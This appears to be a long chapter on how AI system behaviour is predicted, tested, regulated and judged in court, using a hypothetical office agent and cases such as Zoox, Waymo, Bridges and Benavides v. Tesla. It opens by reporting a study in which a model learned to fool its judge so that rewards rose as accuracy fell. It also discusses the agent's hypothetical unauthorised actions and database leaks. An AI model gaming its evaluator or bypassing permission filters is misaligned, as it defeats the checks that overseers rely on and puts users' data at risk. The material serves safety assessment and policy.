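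Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned mathematics from the verdicts of a weaker judge. Without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose as its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The researchers limited the critic to 150 words because in early trials it won almost every time by writing at length.

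An assessor could have two models argue over the office agent's logs and use a program to confirm every quotation. Before relying on the result, the assessor should plant known leaks and check that the critic finds them and that the judge looks at the log entries.

### Finding the assumption that divides the two experts

Unlike the forecasters, the two experts on the office agent can run a decisive test now, but they first need to work out what they disagree about. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises behind such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Definitions are the easiest to check, so it makes sense to start with them. If the developer's expert meant 1 in 1,000,000 actions, and each task takes 50 actions, the rate would be 1 in 20,000 tasks, and most of the gap between the experts would disappear.

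Suppose the joint report confirms that both experts mean tasks and use the same scoring rule. Both also accept the log of 300,000 clean test tasks. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, those tasks should have produced about 300 failures, so the employer's expert must think that customers' work differs from the test. The expert names the terminal as the difference. Each expert then splits the estimate into three parts:

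$$\text{failure rate} = s\,t + (1-s)\,o$$

Here $s$ is the share of tasks that use the terminal, $t$ the failure rate on those tasks, and $o$ the rate on all others. The developer's expert gets a total of 1 in 1,000,000, and the last column shows how that total changes if only the value in that row is replaced with the other expert's.

| | Developer's expert | Employer's expert | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
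| Share using the terminal ($s$) | 2% | 5% | 1 in 790,000 |
| Failures on terminal tasks ($t$) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Failures on other tasks ($o$) | 1 in 1,250,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 460,000 |

The experts disagree almost entirely about terminal tasks. The assessor asks why and learns that the terminal in the mock office couldn't start other programs, but customers' terminals can. The employer's expert thinks a program started from a customer's terminal could send files without passing through the permission filter, but the developer's expert thinks the filter would stop it.

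An engineer can check the developer's expert's claim about the filter in an afternoon by writing a command that starts a program and tries to send a file. If the file gets out, the expert is wrong. But that wouldn't show how often the agent tries this by itself, so the experts also agree to run 300 realistic terminal tasks on an isolated copy of a customer's system. They fix the tasks and the scoring rule in advance, and whoever scores the results doesn't know what either expert predicted.

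The employer's expert expects about six failures, and if that estimate is right, the chance of seeing none is only 0.2%. The developer's expert expects none, with only a 0.3% chance of one or more. If there are six, the developer's claim is almost certainly false, whichever expert is right about how many tasks use the terminal. A single failure would surprise both experts and suggest that both estimates are wrong.

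A clean run would refute the estimate of 1 in 50 but wouldn't establish the developer's claim. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate for terminal tasks would be 1 in 100, and if 5% of tasks use the terminal, that still allows a failure in 1 of 2,000 tasks overall. If the assessor accepts the figures from the employer's expert for the share of terminal tasks and for failures on other tasks, the developer would need about 18,500 clean terminal tasks to support the claim.

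No test before release can determine how often customers will use the terminal, but the developer could avoid the question by releasing version 1 without the terminal. The two experts' estimates would then be 1 in 1,250,000 and 1 in 500,000, and both would support the claim.

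## How regulators decide before a system is released

Even if two experts agree on a test for the office agent, someone with legal authority has to decide what result is good enough. Regulators already make this decision for driverless cars and for medical software that its makers keep retraining, and the European Union has begun to make it for general-purpose AI models. The rules differ in who makes the prediction, how safe the system has to be, and what happens when the prediction is wrong.

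### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Britain's transport secretary may authorise a car to drive itself only after concluding that it can do so safely and legally. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so the Act allows for approved cars sometimes breaking the rules. The minister judges the car for particular places and circumstances, which the authorisation must list. A car might be approved for dry motorways but not for city centres. The list serves the same purpose as the conditions of use in the office agent's claim.

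The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines "safely" as to "an acceptably safe standard", which explains little, so the minister has to publish a statement of safety principles. Section 2 gives the statement two aims: the cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. These aims could conflict. If robotaxis were cheap enough to draw people away from trains, the total number of injuries could rise even if every car were as safe as a careful driver.

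In a draft statement published in June 2026 as part of the consultation *Automated vehicles*, the government points out that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If human drivers as a whole caused 100 injury crashes over some distance, and careful and competent drivers caused 60, an automated car that caused 80 would be safer than average but would still fail to meet the careful and competent standard.

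Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard. The government rejected this because nobody had a measurable definition of one, and because it would add to the international rules now being drafted and so delay the cars' arrival.

The draft also rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, some police forces' collision records are unreliable, and collisions in service happen only after the minister has decided. American data are more plentiful. Research by the robotaxi company Waymo found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. But to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, nearly five times as many. Under the draft principles, any comparison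 should also use similar roads and unimpaired British drivers, and Waymo's figures meet neither condition.

The minister would look at behaviour instead. The draft's ten principles cover matters such as vehicle control, hazards, traffic law, other road users, and weather. Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks, and public roads. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. A proposed United Nations regulation would also require the maker to submit a safety case and let the authorities evaluate its test methods.

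A driving test works for people partly because the examiner can assume abilities that the test doesn't check. Someone who handles a dozen junctions well probably won't mistake a shadow for a wall, but a learned system could handle the same junctions equally well and still make that mistake. This is again the problem of inferring unseen cases from seen ones. The safety case is supposed to address it, so the quality of the regime depends heavily on how critically the agencies read the safety case.

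After approval, a named company remains responsible for keeping the car up to the standard. The minister can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car no longer meets the test, and can suspend it on suspicion while investigating. A single traffic infraction is also a sufficient ground, but the minister doesn't have to act on it. It is reasonable to investigate after one infraction, even though it doesn't show that the approved risk estimate was wrong.

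The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also makes it a criminal offence for a company to give the minister false or misleading information that is relevant to safety. The offence covers companies still seeking approval, so it applies to claims made before release. Section 25 creates an aggravated offence for cases where death or serious injury follows and the correct information would have disclosed a heightened risk.

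No car has yet been through this process. The authorisation provisions were not in force in August 2026, and the minister can't use them until Parliament approves the statement. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the statement to reach Parliament in 2027. Britain opened a separate permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but Popa (2026) reported in September that no one had used it, in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. London's first robotaxis run under ordinary minicab licences, which require a human driver.

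### America's test of equal safety

The United States has no general approval test for driverless cars. Makers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and they need permission only if it doesn't. A robotaxi without a brake pedal breaks a standard that requires one, so its maker has to apply for an exemption.

Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, applied in August 2025 for a temporary exemption for a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Under the test in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), Zoox had to show that complying with parts of eight standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle "with an overall safety level at least equal" to that of compliant vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also had to find that the exemption served the public interest.

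Zoox sent NHTSA a description of the vehicle, nine appendices and answers to the agency's further questions. Some of this was confidential, so the public saw redacted versions. TTD (2026), which represents transport unions, asked the agency in a comment to reject the application, arguing that Zoox hadn't provided enough transparent and verifiable information to show equal safety. NHTSA (2026) accepted Zoox's case in its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, and the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028.

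The finding covers less than it appears to because the agency could assess whether the car stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but not whether the software brakes at the right moment. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that no performance requirements exist for a system that replaces the driver and that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. The equivalent for the office agent would be to certify that its email program delivers messages correctly without checking whether the agent sends them to the right people.

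NHTSA deals with the driving software mainly through conditions that apply after release. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but must report crashes and inappropriate stops and publish maps of where its vehicles operate. The agency can change the conditions or withdraw the exemption. It will also issue "operational authorizations" that may expand as the technology matures, which resembles the gradual release that conservative inference calls for. Zoox may need this supervision, as it recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July because the software might not detect heavy smoke. Quartz (2026) adds that Zoox still needed permits from two California agencies before it could charge for rides in the state.

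Even this limited federal review may disappear. NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, after which makers may no longer need exemptions. It has also started developing performance standards for driving software, which it hopes to complete over the next three years, according to Axios. If NHTSA removes the old requirements before the new ones are ready, a maker could certify a car without pedals, and no federal regulator would assess its driving before release. Tesla hasn't applied for an exemption for its two-seat robotaxi, and Axios thinks it is now unlikely to.

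### When an approved car fails

LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that California banned Waymo's cars from its motorways in November 2026 after several incidents, including one on 5 November in which three cars drove into a construction zone. In June, Waymo had recalled 3,900 cars over a software issue that could send them into closed construction zones. LBC doesn't report whether the November incident had the same cause, but the incident is a good reason to retest a repaired system instead of assuming that the repair worked.

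Waymo still claims far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and that can be true even if its cars handle roadworks badly. This is the best argument for Britain's choice to judge a car's behaviour rather than a single number. The draft British principles mention roadworks, so an examiner could set up a construction zone and watch how a car handles it. California's response was also well targeted, because it barred the cars from the conditions in which they had failed and left the rest of the service running.

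### Approving changes to medical software in advance

A learned system becomes a different system each time its maker retrains it. If a regulator had to review every version, hospitals would wait a long time for improvements, but if it reviewed only the original, its approval would soon mean very little. In 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a way to approve some changes before the maker has made them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices from December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

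- a description of the changes the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for making and testing them, which covers the data, the retraining, the pass marks and the way updates reach users;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks.

For example, software might look for lung tumours in scans from two makes of scanner. The plan might let the developer retrain it for a third make and release the new version if it finds at least 92% of tumours in 1,000 new scans and gets no worse on the first two makes. If it finds only 91%, the developer can't release it under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't describe, such as looking for a different disease, may need a new application.

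The maker submits a plan predicting that any version that passes the plan's tests will be safe and effective, and the FDA decides whether to believe that. The FDA applies the legal standard that already covers the device. Depending on the device's type, this is either reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness or substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. The maker then runs the tests itself, but the FDA can inspect its records, and releasing a change that breaches the plan is illegal.

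Repeated attempts make passing the test weaker evidence that a system is good enough. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker trains ten such versions and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the maker tests all ten on the same scans, it gradually learns what scores well on those scans. A good plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the maker to report the failed ones.

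The office agent's developer could write a plan for version 2. It might allow retraining on new kinds of calendar task but no new tools, and require 300,000 fresh test tasks without an unauthorised action. Customers would then know in advance what an update could change. The plan would be much less useful if retraining could change the agent's behaviour in ways the tests don't cover. Nobody can rule that out as confidently for a language model as for software that only marks tumours on scans.

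### What Europe asks of general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can release them without getting permission, but providers of the most advanced models must assess them themselves. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft.

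The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice turns these duties into a procedure. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, a signatory estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability, a score or a description in words. The signatory compares the estimate with limits it set beforehand, allows a safety margin, and releases the model only if the risk is acceptable.

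Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate. These forecasts will be among the easiest in the field to check, because each gives a date that can be compared with when the signatory actually has such a model.

By the time of release, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a report with its evaluations and its reasons for accepting the risk. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the provider can't find anyone qualified.

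The main weakness is that the provider both sets the limit and makes the estimate. Levy and Perl wanted a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate before anyone measures it, but the code leaves that decision to the provider. A provider with a lenient limit and an honest estimate could follow the procedure exactly and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

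The European Commission can now challenge such a decision. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself, and requiring a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly apply after release, so a provider that misjudges a risk may learn of the mistake only when people are already using the model.

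These rules would have little effect on the office agent if its developer had bought the underlying model from someone else. The duties would fall on the model's provider, and a leaked client database is too small a harm to count as a systemic risk.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a risk assessment but no outside audit. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to $1 billion of damage in one incident. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller developers of equally large models have lighter duties. They must disclose basic facts, such as the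 model's intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law sets no maximum risk, so a developer could report a high risk and still release the model.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies instead on published safety frameworks and incident reports.

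HB 3506, a bill introduced in Illinois in 2025, called for developers to publish regular risk assessments and hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether they had followed their own safety protocol. The auditor would catch a developer that ran only 30,000 of the 300,000 tests it had promised, but would find no violation if the developer had promised only 30,000. Legislators can rewrite these bills heavily, as happened in New York, so a developer should check the current text before relying on any summary.

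### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, which for AI systems is most of the time, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose the developer of the office agent claims that it fails at most once in 100,000 tasks, and tests it on 300,000. If the developer has to prove the claim with 95% confidence, it may release the agent only if there are no failures. If the regulator has to prove the claim false with the same confidence, it can block the agent only if there are seven or more failures, because an agent that just met the claimed rate would produce that many about 3% of the time.

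| True failure rate | Chance of release if the developer must prove the claim | Chance of release if the regulator must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 (half the claimed rate) | 22% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50,000 (twice the claimed rate) | 0.2% | 61% |

If the developer bears the burden of proof, the regulator usually keeps a good agent off the market, whereas if the regulator bears it, a bad agent usually gets through. More testing reduces both errors, but for a given number of tests, who should bear the burden depends on which error is worse. Blocking a good agent may well be the worse error when the agent files documents, but hardly anyone would say that about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

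NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a US government report that draws on public comments, includes the case for putting the burden of proof on developers. The campaign groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued that companies should have to prove their products aren't harmful, instead of leaving underfunded agencies or injured users to prove harm. The developer also has the model, the logs and the staff who trained it, so it can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else.

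Licensing is the strictest approach, because the developer can't release a system until a regulator is satisfied. OpenAI supported licences for future generations of the most capable models. The non-profit SaferAI wanted most of the risk assessment to happen before training, arguing that a model can be dangerous during training. The prediction evaluations that Chan proposed could help a licensing authority decide how far to trust a developer's own tests.

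Opponents fear that licences would protect the companies that already dominate the market. Engine, which represents start-ups, warned of a "regulatory moat". The cost of testing supports that warning, because the number of tests needed depends on the claimed failure rate, not the company's size. Checking 300,000 tasks by hand takes about 25,000 hours, which costs $1 million at $40 an hour. A large developer could easily afford that, but a start-up with $2 million would have to spend half of it before its first sale. OpenAI's support for licensing made some people more suspicious, though a policy that suits a large company can still be a good one.

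Another objection, from ICLE, a law and economics centre, was that waiting for permission could delay even the correction of errors in products already in use. Change control plans partly answer this, because a developer with an approved plan can release corrections it covers without asking again. Trail of Bits, a security company, objected that the term "AI system" is so broad that a general licence would cover much ordinary software. That is a strong argument against licensing everything, and NTIA accepted that mandatory certification of all AI systems would be impractical, but the argument doesn't apply to licences for a short list of dangerous uses.

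NTIA concluded that the benefits of requiring proof before release have to be balanced against keeping the market easy to enter. California exempts developers below a revenue threshold from its main duties, which protects start-ups but ties the rules to the company's income when the danger depends on the model. A regulator could instead reduce the cost of proof by maintaining its own bank of secret test tasks and a tested automatic scorer, and charging each developer according to its size. Start-ups would then have to meet the same standard as other developers, but at a price they could afford.

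## How courts treat predictions about AI behaviour

A court may have to judge a prediction about the office agent at three points. Before the release, a client whose records the agent will handle may ask a judge to stop it. If a regulator forecasts few failures and approves the agent on that basis, someone may challenge the forecast. If the agent later leaks the client database, the client may sue and argue that the developer should have foreseen the leak. Each case has its own legal test, so an estimate that meets one may fail another.

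### Stopping a release before any harm occurs

In the United States, the test for a preliminary injunction (an order that lasts until the trial) comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party asking for the order must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. In that case, environmental groups wanted limits on the Navy's sonar training because of the danger to whales. The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court held that the harm must be likely.

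This test is hard for the client to meet because it requires a single harm that is both likely and irreparable. If the agent only just meets its claimed rate, it will take about two unauthorised actions a day across all customers, so some harm is almost certain. But most of that harm will come from misdirected emails and similar errors, which an apology or some money can put right. A leak of the whole database may be irreparable, but the ten experts' median estimate of its probability was 1% a year.

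Judge Richard Posner weighed the same factors differently in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). On his formula, a court should grant the order if

$$P\,H_p > (1-P)\,H_d$$

where $P$ is the chance that the party asking for the order will win at trial, $H_p$ the harm to that party if the judge refuses, and $H_d$ the harm to the other side if the judge grants it. Suppose the client has a 30% chance of winning and would lose $2 million, while a delay would cost the developer $500,000. The two sides of the formula are $600,000 and $350,000, so the client gets the order. Under *Winter* it probably wouldn't, since a 30% chance of winning is not a likely win.

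A lawsuit based on fear of a catastrophe can fail before a court considers its merits. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm didn't give them standing, the right to bring a case. Someone who sued to stop an AI training run because of a small risk of extinction would probably face the same obstacle.

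English courts are more flexible, at least in principle. For an order that lasts until trial, *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975) requires only a serious question to try. The judge then considers whether money could compensate either side and where the balance of convenience lies. An injunction against harm that hasn't happened yet, called a quia timet injunction, requires more. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker feared that a heap of alkali waste would eventually pollute the river his mill used. The judge wanted proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage, and dismissed the claim, partly because someone might find a way to make the waste harmless in time. *Vastint Leeds v Persons Unknown* (2018) requires a strong probability of a legal wrong and harm so grave that damages would be inadequate.

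In *Hooper v Rogers* (1975), where a neighbour's digging threatened to undermine a farmhouse years later, the Court of Appeal said that the probability of harm a claimant must show depends on what is just in the circumstances. A claimant could therefore argue that a 1% chance of a very grave harm should count for more than a 1% chance of a minor one.

### Challenging a regulator's forecast

A court that reviews an American agency's forecast asks whether the agency reached it reasonably, without deciding whether it is right. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant environmental effect, although no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the assumption. According to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric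 Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, the Court relied on the Commission's conservative estimates of other risks and its openness about the scientific uncertainty. The Court said that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The United States still has no permanent store for waste from its power plants, so nobody can check the forecast.

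Agencies can still lose if they don't explain their reasoning. Later the same month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court rejected NHTSA's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had predicted that many drivers would detach the belts, but it hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Court suspended an air pollution plan designed for 23 states because the agency hadn't adequately explained whether the plan still made sense if some of them dropped out. Sparse data are less of a problem. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court upheld a forecast about media ownership that rested on thin evidence, and held that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies.

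*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the rule, in place since *Chevron* (1984), that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means, but the Court said that review of an agency's fact-finding and policy choices remains deferential. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond, 2024), written shortly before the ruling, separates expertise in statutes and policy from the scientific and technical competence that the Court emphasised in *Baltimore Gas*. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court again told judges to defer substantially to an agency, this time over which environmental effects of a planned railway it should study.

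A court would probably accept NHTSA's technical judgement on whether the Zoox robotaxi stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal. The exemption also raises a question about the statute, which is whether an "overall safety level" includes how well the software drives. NHTSA thinks it has no authority to demand more, but after *Loper Bright* a court wouldn't have to agree.

If a regulator approved the office agent, someone challenging the approval would therefore do better to attack the regulator's reasoning than to offer a different estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a critic had pointed out that the 300,000 tasks came from 3,000 templates. The regulator could easily lose if it had ignored the point, but would probably win if it had answered with reasons, even if other experts disagreed with the answer.

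English courts also give agencies extra leeway on scientific and predictive questions. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2016), the Court of Appeal accepted the agency's assessment of how a fisherman's traps affected salmon. The Supreme Court later ruled for the fisherman on the separate ground that he should have been compensated.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

The Court of Appeal had no forecast to defer to in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned live facial recognition that police had already used in Cardiff to compare people in crowds with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued. The court found the practice unlawful on three grounds: officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, the data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had breached its duty to consider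 equality.

The equality ground was that the force had never tried to find out, by itself or through an independent check, whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer kept the details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. A member of the force had reviewed the system's alerts and seen no sign of bias. But the system deleted the faces of people who matched nobody on the watchlist, so no one could calculate what share of each group it wrongly flagged.

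The force said it had no evidence of bias. The court answered that the force had a duty to look for it, but did not find that the software was biased. This is sound reasoning about evidence as well as law, because a force that never looked for bias could not have found it, so its lack of evidence doesn't help an assessor judge whether the software is biased. The duty applies to public authorities, so it wouldn't bind the private developer of the office agent, but it would bind a council that bought the agent.

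### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved both an agency's judgement of risk and requests for injunctions. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

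Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it fought two cases because the government had used two different statutes. In California, a judge temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic in late August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". Axios expected the government to appeal.

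In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they also had to balance the hardships, and MeriTalk quotes them as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in May that a government unhappy with a model could choose not to buy it.

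The dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain designation gives developers little idea of how a court would judge a prediction about an AI system's behaviour. Such a designation is supposed to be a forecast, since both statutes concern the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. But the two sides mainly disagreed about which uses Anthropic would allow, and in April the D.C. Circuit weighed harms to Anthropic's finances and to military procurement. Neither that disagreement nor those harms depended on an estimate of how Claude would behave.

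### Which expert predictions a court will hear

Judges decide whether a jury hears an expert. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), an American federal judge considers whether the expert's method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether other experts accept it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this scrutiny to engineers and other experts who aren't scientists.

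A good method can still lead to a bad conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on a study in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, and that the expert's own assurance doesn't fill it.

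Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires expert testimony to help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts had left these questions to the jury. Since a 2023 amendment, the party that calls the expert has had to show the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met. That seems wise, because mock jurors in earlier experiments often missed flaws in research.

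Suppose the developer calls an expert who relies on the 300,000 clean test tasks. How easily the testimony gets in depends on what the expert concludes from them:

| The expert's opinion | What the developer must also show |
|---|---|
| On tasks like these, the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | The tasks were unrelated and the scorer didn't miss leaks |
| In customers' offices, the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | The tasks also resembled customers' work, with the same tools and filter |
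| The agent didn't leak this client's database | Evidence about this leak, such as access logs |

The first opinion uses a standard method with a known error rate. But if the tasks came from 3,000 templates, the expert has applied the method badly, and the data support only a much weaker claim. The second opinion has a gap like the one in *Joiner* if the mock office had no terminal and the client's office did. A judge could admit the first opinion and exclude the second.

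The third opinion fails no matter how good the tests were. A leak by the agent was improbable in advance, but so was a leak by an employee or a burglar. Once the database has leaked, the court has to compare these improbable explanations, and the test results cover only one of them.

The judge has to decide whether it is more likely than not that the expert's statistical method suits the data. That standard is unrelated to the expert's 95% confidence level, and a judge could easily reject a calculation made at 99.9% confidence because the method doesn't suit the data.

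### Evidence that an AI system produced

Rule 702 applies when a person testifies. But suppose the client uses a language model to infer from the agent's logs that the agent sent the database to a competitor, then offers the printout through a clerk who only ran the model. A proposed Rule 707 would cover such evidence. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the original text, which applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted basic scientific instruments.

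According to Proskauer, the Advisory Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no existing problem that required a rule. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided to consult technology experts in the autumn before sending it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

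The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a party could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the committee's draft note, judges should ask whether the system was validated in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side has had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show from the system's training and validation that it rarely makes mistakes. Since nobody can fully explain a large language model's answers, the client in this example would have to rely on validation, for instance by planting known leaks in similar logs and counting how many the model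 finds.

### When a court says that harm was foreseeable

After an injury, a court asks what the defendant should have expected, as well as what it did expect. In American negligence law, one influential test comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability of harm $P$ times the size of the loss $L$:

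$$B < P\,L$$

The expert panel put the chance of a successful hidden-email attack on the agent at about 10% a year. Suppose such an attack would cost $2 million, and a $50,000 change to the agent would halve that chance. The change would save $100,000 a year on average, so omitting it would be careless under this test.

In English law, *Bolton v Stone* (1951) and the two *Wagon Mound* cases show how much liability can depend on small probabilities. In *Bolton*, a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club could reasonably ignore so small a risk. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), a ship spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, which later caught fire. The Privy Council held that the ship's charterers weren't liable for the damage because, on the evidence,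 nobody could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), other victims of the same fire won because they had better evidence that a ship's engineer would have recognised a slight risk of fire, and because stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The wharf's owners, who had sued first and lost, had a reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because their own welders had been working above the oil.

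The developer of the office agent can't plausibly say that unauthorised actions were unforeseeable, because its own claim allows for some. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, or that a leak of the entire database was a different kind of harm from the misdirected emails it expected. But a client can quote a developer's claim against it whether the developer said "never" or gave a small rate.

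### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had pressed the accelerator and was going 62 mph, though Autopilot would have kept the car to 45 mph there. He then dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, records that the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and never used its emergency brakes.

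Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who admitted that watching the road was his job. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that he might have crashed without Autopilot. But according to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was meant only for highways and limited-access roads, and Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, put the car in park, and drove on with Autopilot running again. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of it.

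Fortune (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom threw out the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation but allowed the family to seek punitive damages. She also held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The law firm WSHB reports that the court thought stricter limits on where Autopilot worked might have reduced foreseeable misuse. At the trial, the engineering professor Missy Cummings testified that Tesla already had problems with drivers ignoring its warnings, and that other carmakers blocked such systems on unsuitable roads (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025).

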